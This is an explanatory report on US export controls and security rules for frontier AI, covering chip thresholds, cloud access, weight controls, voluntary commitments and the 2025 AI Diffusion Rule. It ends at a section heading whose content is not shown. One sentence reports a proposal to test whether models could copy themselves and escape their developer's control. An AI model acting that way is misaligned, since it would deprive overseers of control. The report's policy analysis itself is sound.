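# Industry positions on export controls and security rules for frontier AI models

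## How export controls reach AI, and who is arguing

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the fastest AI chips from Chinese buyers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them for the first time to AI models that a company was already selling. Chipmakers, cloud providers, AI developers and security officials disagree about both steps. They also disagree about whether the government should test frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time) before release, and whether anyone should deliberately slow their development.

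Almost everyone in the dispute argues from national security, and most also have a product to sell or power to protect. Much of the disagreement depends on what legally counts as an export.

### The statute and its definitions

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (Crowell & Moring, 2018) highlighted two of its provisions. The first gave permanent authority to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military or similar uses. The second directed the Commerce Department to set up a process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to require licences for them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)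 writes and enforces the regulations.

Congress also set a policy of restraint in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter. The government is to use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy, and "only to the extent necessary" either to restrict items that would harm US security by adding significantly to another country's military potential or to further foreign policy. Chipmakers can cite the limits in this policy, while defence officials can cite its security purpose. Congress and the executive branch have struggled for decades to balance security against the competitiveness of exporters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

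Most of the later argument depends on two definitions from the same chapter. An "item" is a commodity, software or technology. An "export" is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call a release inside the country a deemed export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Permanent residents of the United States and people with protected status, such as refugees, are not "foreign persons". So showing controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in a California office is an export to China, but showing them to a Chinese colleague with a green card is not.

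### One chip sale, from classification to decision

Suppose an American supplier wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a data-centre company in China. The supplier must first check whether the EAR apply to the chips. BIS's *Part 734* applies the EAR to every item in the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, and certain foreign products made with specified American technology or software. The chips are therefore covered, and fabricating a chip abroad does not by itself exempt it. But some items subject to the EAR do not need a licence.

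Whether an item needs an export licence depends first on its classification. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of numbered entries. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, which BIS rewrote into two simpler paragraphs, .a and .b, in an October 2023 rule published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Computers and servers built around such chips have their own entry, 4A090. An item with no entry is labelled EAR99 and needs a licence only if another rule about the destination, buyer or use requires one.

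The measure of speed in these rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a raw count of operations would depend on which number format the maker advertised. TPP multiplies that count by bit length to put the formats on one scale. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12,000,000 TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which is about 16,000 TPP per chip. That corresponds to roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (1,000 × 16 = 16,000), or 2,000 trillion at 8 bits (2,000 × 8 = 16,000). The order of 1,000 chips comes to about 16 million TPP.

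The need for a licence also depends on the destination and the buyer. China is in Country Group D:5, the list of places under a US arms embargo, along with Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. The supplier therefore needs an export licence, which is case-by-case permission from BIS to send a controlled item to a given destination or person. It would still need one if the order went through a subsidiary in Singapore, because since November 2023 the requirement has also depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

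The supplier must also check the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations. Exporting to them requires a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In September 2025 the list held about 3,400 parties, about 1,100 of them Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. The regulations allow licence exceptions for ordinary buyers but not for listed ones, as the copy of the rule in Chan Robles' *Title 15* shows.

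A supplier's application to export AI chips must include a purchase order and the total TPP of the shipment, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, and BIS will generally license no more chips than the order specifies. BIS considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may also review any application.

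BIS sets presumptions for reviewing license applications. Its end-use rule, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, is a fair sample of how they worked in early 2025. Buyers headquartered in a D:5 country faced a presumption of denial. Buyers from the United States or a group of friendly countries had a presumption of approval, unless a company from a D:5 country held a majority stake in them. Most other applications had no presumption either way. A presumption of denial is weaker than a ban, but a supplier facing one may reasonably decide not to apply.

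BIS revised its policy for advanced chips bound for China in January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes terms that still apply after delivery. The exporter must confirm that no barred user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, and the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers. These terms are meant to prevent diversion, the movement of a controlled item from its approved buyer to a barred user. By statute, a new end use or end user within the same foreign country after delivery is an "in-country transfer", which can require separate permission.

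Instead of first issuing a general rule, BIS can act more quickly by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item. Under the end-use rule, BIS may do this when it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a prohibited use. A designated senior official may give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. A competitor with a similar product may receive no letter, but it must still follow the published requirements.

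### Chips, weights and remote use

A Chinese company that wants the output of an American AI system could buy chips and train or run a model itself. It could obtain a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run the model. Or it could open an account and use somebody else's chips or model over a network. The practical result may be similar in each case, but the legal position differs.

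Export controls are easiest to apply to chips, because a chip is a physical good that someone has to carry across a border, and the supplier knows at least the first buyer. Controlling chips becomes harder after they arrive.

Weights are a file, and transmitting a file abroad "in any manner" is an export if the file counts as software or technology. BIS acted on that view in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The rule created a control-list entry, 4E091, that covered only the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models that users can reach only through a service run by the developer or a partner. BIS never enforced the scheme and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

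The EAR exclude published information and software. On the ordinary reading, this puts open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, outside the regulations, while weights that a developer guards can still be subject to a licence requirement. That is awkward for anyone who sees export control as a way to contain dangerous capability, because the controls apply least to the weights that spread most widely.

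Remote use has been the hardest for export controls to reach because of a letter that BIS (2009) sent to a company asking about cloud computing. BIS answered that providing computing capacity is a service. The provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, so the EAR do not apply, and the provider need not ask about the customer's nationality. If the customer sends the results abroad, the provider is not the exporter of those results. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning from hardware to programs, concluding that a foreign user who runs software on an American server without downloading it has received no export of software.

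A commercial AI model fits that pattern closely. The user sends a prompt, the server runs the model and returns text, and the weights stay on the server. Export-control experts therefore objected to the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). They said that developers generally offer remote access to models rather than exporting them, and that the regulations do not control remote access.

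The deemed-export rule does not obviously fill the gap, because it requires a "release". BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines this as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an exchange of it in speech or writing. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, a compliance page for researchers, states that a foreign national in the United States may operate a controlled item without a licence, but may need one to receive the technology or source code behind it. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a program sees the answer but learns nothing about the model's weights.

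The gap is only partial. Even in 2009 BIS warned that an American provider needs a licence if it knows its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability. The 2014 letter adds a less noticed reservation that technology (as opposed to software) might still be exported when the server returns processed data. On that reasoning, a reply containing controlled design data could be an export even if the model's weights never moved. BIS did not develop this reasoning, which would justify controls on particular answers more readily than on a whole model.

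BIS can regulate rented chips more easily than a model hosted on a server in Virginia, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre is an item that somebody exported. BIS can attach conditions to that export and issue warnings about it. In May 2025 it warned that supplying data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies is a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to the summary in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The November 2026 rule on rented chips goes further by classing a change in what an installed chip does, and for whom, as an in-country transfer.

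BIS may not have the authority even for chips. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 statute to cloud access, but Congress has not done so. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS apparently thought it needed the change. In BIS's favour, the 2009 letter is an opinion on one company's facts, with an express warning that other facts may lead to other obligations, and an agency can revise its reading of its own regulations. But an agency cannot revise definitions that Congress wrote, and the statutory definition of "item" does not list services.

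### Instruments outside export law

Export controls are one of several tools for governing frontier AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models with their developers' consent, which lets officials examine a model before its public release. The government can also set conditions when it buys AI, but a developer can refuse them, as Anthropic did when it would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A president can direct agencies by executive order within days, but a successor can withdraw the order just as quickly. Statutes last longer but take longer to pass, as the remote-access bill suggests. Developers also set their own safety policies, which can include precautionary limits, meaning restrictions on training or releasing a model that a company adopts before anyone has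 shown harm. Anthropic, for example, held its Mythos model back from wide release because of its hacking abilities, though no export rule required it to.

### What each party sells

Nvidia sells chips, so every licence requirement means a delayed or lost order. Customers with headquarters in China brought the company $7.9 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8 per cent of its revenue, according to the filing cited in Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Tighter rules could take that revenue away, but the figure doesn't show how much looser rules might add, since Nvidia earned it with controls already in force. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, made the case against restriction in person until he resigned as chief executive in November 2026. The company has argued that controls squander an American lead without improving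 security. It called the AI Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. Rules on who may use a finished model cost a chipmaker much less.

Cloud providers, which rent out access to chips, benefited from the 2009 opinion because it let them take foreign customers without asking about nationality. They have the most to lose from any rule that makes them check who owns the account holder. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and that a refusal to answer is itself a warning sign. American providers also have an interest, which foreign providers share less, in rules that license chips by country but exempt buyers with US headquarters. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New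 Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule does this for five countries. Under such an exemption, a local competitor waits for a licence from BIS while the American company files monthly reports. The remote-access part of the same rule has no such exemption.

Strict chip controls suit closed-model developers such as Anthropic commercially, whatever their security merits, because they fall mainly on Chinese competitors. But these developers sell access to their models, so controls on access restrict their own product. To comply with a bar on foreign nationals, a developer would have to know the nationality of everyone who reaches the model, including through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that such a bar can cover foreign employees whose office tools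 send requests to the model automatically, and that Anthropic switched the models off for all customers when it faced one. Government testing is a smaller burden, mostly of time, and a company that passes can cite the result to its customers.

Open-weight developers give their models away and try to make money in other ways, such as hosting or support. The exclusion for published software matters more to them than to anyone else. Pre-release review is the bigger threat, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Officials with doubts about an open model therefore have to act before it is published, whereas a closed-model developer can change the safeguards after release if problems appear.

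Commerce officials have no sales at stake in a new rule. It gives them discretion, along with more applications to process and more legal challenges to answer, and the 2018 policy requires them to weigh the cost to American exporters. They also don't always write the rules themselves. BIS described the November 2026 rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split inside the government.

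Under the U.S. Code, the President is to rely on the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, among others, in running export controls. Defence and intelligence officials have reason to prefer the stricter rule in doubtful cases, because they would have to deal with a foreign army that had a better model, while lost chip sales do not reduce their budgets. They are also buyers, and want the best American models for their own work with few limits on how they use them. An official may therefore press a developer to tighten its safeguards against foreign users and also to relax its conditions for the Pentagon.

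## The first chip controls and the first safety promises, 2022 to 2024

The chip controls began in late August 2022, when the US government sent notices to Nvidia and its rival AMD restricting certain exports, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes in its client alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The general rule followed on 7 October.

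Between the two, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking at a technology conference. He said the United States had been content to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies, but for advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022). Under the old policy, the best chip an American company could sell to China improved as the frontier moved, but under a fixed limit it stays the same, so the exporter loses more of its product range every year.

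### The October 2022 rule

The rule controlled chips that both scored 4,800 or more on the measure later named total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), a chip running 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits would just meet the first threshold. The rule included the second threshold because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. These chips must constantly pass results to each other, so a fast chip with a slow connection spends part of its time waiting.

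BIS justified the rule on military grounds, arguing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. Yet the licence requirement covered every buyer in China, with a presumption of denial. BIS explained such breadth when discussing the parts of the rule on chipmaking, saying that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which products have a military use. Those parts restricted the machines that make advanced chips and the help Americans could give to Chinese chip factories. Without them, China could have responded to the ban by making the chips itself. Chinese engineers working in the United States were less affected, because the new licence requirement for advanced chips and related technology did not cover deemed exports, which are releases of controlled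 technology to foreign nationals inside the country.

The NZ Herald described the package as the most stringent US technology controls on China in decades. Sullivan called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a short list of technologies.

Officials could have tried to control data, algorithms or trained models instead of computing power. The fullest argument for their choice came from outside government, sixteen months after the rule. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed to four properties of computing power. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable because sellers can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy a file. Computing power is easy to count. And very few companies carry out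 the hardest steps in the supply chain, such as chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography.

Several of these researchers worked at OpenAI, and they did not endorse any particular policy. They also acknowledged that chip controls have weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, some dangerous specialised models need little of it, and controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. These weaknesses suggest that chip controls would delay a determined country for a while but probably not stop it.

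### Chips built to fit the rule

Nvidia found a legal way around the rule within a month. The rule covered only chips that met both of its tests, so the company could leave its chips' calculating speed alone and slow their connections. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) calls this "a clever tweak" to the A100 and H100, Nvidia's leading AI chips, which were then relabeled the A800 and H800. Nvidia said at the time, correctly, that the A800 complied with the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to a news story republished as TNN Support's *US surprises Nvidia by speeding up new AI chip export ban*.

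The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, with TPP rounded for the H100 and H800.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H800 was a serious gap in the controls. It had more than three times the controlled level of processing performance, yet Chinese companies could buy it legally for most of a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

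BIS closed the gap in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that it had learned of chips outside the first rule that offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the connection-speed test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself. It also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

Without this measure, a buyer could have replaced each banned chip with several smaller ones. The strictest category now included any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower category covered data-centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of these chips could notify BIS and wait 25 days to see whether the government objected. Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 remained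 exempt, but Nvidia (2023) reported that its RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded that limit.

The new rule also extended the licence requirement to a longer list of countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. Applications to export to most of those countries carried a presumption of approval. BIS also asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules for checking their customers, an early sign of the dispute over rented chips.

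Nvidia redesigned its chips again, replacing the A800 and H800 with the H20, L20 and L2, as South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported. The H20 shows how closely a company can design a chip to a limit. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points under the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip of that speed would have been restricted. But it kept the fast connections that the new rule no longer counted, and it had more memory bandwidth than the H100, which is important for running a finished model. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well because of those two features, according to an Nvidia filing. A long dispute over its sale followed.

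Smuggling and rental also weakened the rules. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for reports that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained restricted chips through smuggling and rented others through the cloud. It put the number of restricted chips already in China at 40,000 to 50,000. A single company with all of them would have enough for several large training runs, but smaller firms held some.

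### What the chip industry said

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade body, accepted the purpose of the controls but objected to their breadth. On the day of the first rule, its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) asked the government to apply the rule "in a targeted way" and together with allies. The following summer, its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) urged officials to impose no further restrictions until they had consulted the industry and assessed the effects. It also argued that losing Chinese customers would undercut the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that gave $52 billion to American chipmaking and research. When the government issued the October 2023 rule anyway, the association's *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023) warned that broad controls imposed by one country "encourage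 overseas customers to look elsewhere". SEMI (2023), which represents the wider supply chain, raised the same risk in milder terms.

Companies made more practical complaints in their formal comments on the first rule. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the text, and that smaller exporters would refuse lawful orders out of caution. Others wanted consultation beforehand and more time to comply. BIS rejected the first complaint but still simplified the calculations. It told those who wanted more time that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

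Events a few weeks later supported BIS on that point. The October 2023 rule was due to take effect after 30 days. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2023) relayed, Nvidia was trying to deliver some orders meant for 2024 before the deadline, and Chinese orders worth $5 billion were at risk. The government then told Nvidia that the rule applied to its data-centre chips immediately, as Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported.

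The controls hurt Nvidia's business in China, but the damage was hard to see in its overall results. China's share of its data-centre revenue fell from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage by early 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Over the same financial year, the company's net profit rose 581 per cent to $29.8 billion. Nvidia could sell elsewhere nearly every chip it was unable to sell in China, as it had told investors when the rule came out. That weakens the claim that the controls would deprive American chipmakers of money for research, at least while demand exceeded supply. It doesn't address the warning about customers looking elsewhere, which concerned what Chinese buyers and chipmakers would do over many years. Nvidia said in its annual report, quoted by ABC 17 News, that its competitive position had already suffered and that further changes could shut it out of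 China altogether.

### A request for licences, and promises instead

OpenAI, the best-known AI developer, asked for more rules while chipmakers were asking for fewer. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capability and be able to withdraw licences. He also called for audits by independent experts and for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Asked where the threshold should lie, he said that computing power would be an easier measure than capability but a less accurate one. He wanted smaller companies and open-source developers to be exempt from these rules. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing the same month.

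Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones. Others thought the proposal was self-serving. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that requiring a licence to train models would be like requiring one to write code, and predicted that it would concentrate power in a few hands. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

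Licensing would have favoured incumbents even if Altman was sincere. A licence has a fixed cost that is negligible for a large company. Open-weight developers face a further difficulty, because an agency that revokes a licence cannot recall a model whose weights have been released. Altman's proposed exemption for small developers would partly address these problems, but only until such a developer built a competitive model. The critics' argument about who would benefit from licensing does not settle whether the most capable models are dangerous enough to require it.

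Congress passed no licensing law. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies promised to test new models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights against theft, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. In September 2023 Anthropic separately promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

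No agency could enforce these commitments. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. These low scores could reflect secrecy as much as neglect, since a company may guard its weights well but disclose little about how. In either case, outsiders could not check whether companies were protecting their weights, the commitment that mattered most for national security.

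### The reporting duty at 10^26 operations

President Biden turned some of the promises into a legal duty on 30 October 2023, in an executive order on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government direct industry and demand information from it. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the largest models on their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. It did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

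Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A rough calculation gives the scale. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and in practice might sustain 40 per cent of that in training. So 25,000 of them manage about 10^19 operations per second, and

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

No publicly known model had used that much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that GPT-4 had used about a fifth as much. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which partly addressed the problem of small but dangerous models. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

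The threshold was easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it, but this also made it a crude guide to danger. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights the company published in July 2024, was among the most capable open models of its day, yet its training used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to require reports. In September BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly filings, but never finalized it. Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, which he said hindered innovation. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months.

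### Whether to control the weights

The order also asked Commerce to study open weights. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its findings in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance what signs of danger to look for, and be ready to act if they appeared.

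Marginal risk is a sensible standard, because a model that only repeats a textbook adds no danger. But it can lead officials to act too late, since the clearest evidence of harm may come from a model that has already been released and can't be withdrawn. The NTIA proposed testing models and tracking the trend, which depended on the government knowing what developers were building. The government lost one source of that information six months later, when the reporting duty was revoked.

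For closed models, the concern was theft of the weights. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to attacking the supply chain, and defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

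| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
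| SL5 | Leading state agency, top priority | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion |

The early steps were to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and harden the software that connects to them. The researchers judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the government's security agencies. The scheme gave companies and officials a common scale, and Google DeepMind later used it in its safety framework. However, no one could confirm a level by attempting a billion-dollar theft, and the scheme rested on expert judgement.

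Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drew a different conclusion from the same weakness, arguing in July 2024 that China could steal closed models anyway, so keeping them closed would mostly deprive American allies and smaller companies of them. This argument is persuasive for a company at SL2 but much less so for one at SL4, and it doesn't account for everyone who could download an open model but could never steal a closed one. Commerce took the opposite view in January 2025, when it put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control.

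## The AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal, January to May 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Earlier chip controls had applied to China and a list of other countries. The new rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world, but exempted most sales that officials thought low-risk. The rule's published text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives two reasons for this wide reach. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Officials also expected the most dangerous models to come from a few very large clusters of chips, and wanted those clusters in places where diversion was unlikely.

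Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The delay gave companies time to prepare and comment, but it also left President Trump to decide whether to keep the rule. Shortly before the deadline, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that his administration had signalled it would repeal the rule and replace it with a simpler one.

### Three groups of countries

The first group contained the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based there could buy chips without a licence, but had to certify once that it would neither pass them outside the group nor rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold.

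The rule was strictest for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, for which BIS kept its existing presumption of denial.

All other countries, about 150 by the count in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), fell into a middle group. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) notes that this group included close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel. For a country to join the first group, BIS required that its government have measures against diversion and that its companies be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The second requirement leaves a lot to judgement. The resulting groups split the European Union, with Spain in the first and Poland in the middle.

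The rule capped each middle-group country at a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. BIS would presume approval of licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that. It could double the cap for a government that promised to protect the chips.

The cap applied only to ordinary licences. The table converts every limit that a middle-group buyer faced into H100s.

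| Route | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with full government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

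### The exemption for small orders

A middle-group buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence. In H100s that is

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips.

This matches the figure in Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which valued such an order at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 a chip. The allowance was set in computing power, so it covered fewer chips if they were faster. Anthropic's comment lists Nvidia's newer GB200 at 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 40,000 TPP, so the exemption would have covered about 670 of them.

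BIS described the exempt quantities as well below what the most advanced models require. One buyer's yearly allowance still came to about 83 per cent of the computing power of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using for V3.

Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a public summary of its comment, warned that people could avoid scrutiny by making several purchases just under the limit. The rule already forbade this for a single buyer, because the allowance covered everything the buyer received from all sellers in a calendar year. The buyer had to certify its running total, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping. Sales through distributors did not qualify for the allowance.

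But a smuggler could have set up ten shell companies, which together could have received 17,000 H100s a year without any of the chips counting towards a country's cap. Anthropic's proposal to lower the allowance would have made this scheme more cumbersome. It would also have required more hospitals and universities to apply to BIS for licences, without helping BIS find out who owned the shell companies.

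### Approved data-centre operators

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to BIS for one of two kinds of operator approval. The "universal" kind, for companies based in the first group, let the holder build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group without a licence for each. The holder had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power within the first group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 70,000 of them in Poland and 250,000 across all middle-group countries.

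A "national" approval was for companies based elsewhere, such as a Polish or Indian data-centre operator. Its limit rose every quarter until the end of 2026. BIS set the limits about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. It intended to let middle-group companies train good models, but not the best ones.

Chips under either approval did not count towards the national cap, and one country could have several approved operators. A country could therefore host more than 50,000 chips, but generally only through an American cloud company or after a long security review by several US agencies. A government that wanted computing power under its own control had good reason to object to these conditions.

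### The control on weights

Entry 4E091, the first control on model weights, applied to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same threshold as the reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 executive order. BIS chose this threshold because the weights of smaller models were already stored on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It acknowledged that training operations were only a proxy for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures.

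BIS gave two reasons for treating weights more strictly than chips. Someone who holds the weights can more easily remove a developer's safeguards. Anyone can also copy a weights file, so one leak could put a model permanently in the hands of a terrorist group or a hostile army. BIS therefore presumed denial of licences for destinations outside the first group. Companies based in the first group could still store weights in a middle-group country without a licence if they met security requirements, which they had until January 2026 to put in place. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

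BIS put no new restriction on using a model through an app or a programming interface. It also did not require licences for the foreign employees of companies based in the first group, so an American developer could let a Chinese engineer in California work with controlled weights.

The rule also exempted open weights. No known open model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. They also thought open weights helped independent researchers study the risks and small companies build products such as translation tools. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the danger. A company that fine-tuned an open model also stayed exempt if it added only a limited amount of training.

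The rule exempted closed weights if the model was less capable than the best open model, because nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a better one was free. The exemption applied no matter who had published the open model, so a Chinese company that released a very strong one could have freed many American closed models from the control. The range of controlled weights would also have shrunk as the gap between open and closed models narrowed.

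### What the companies asked for

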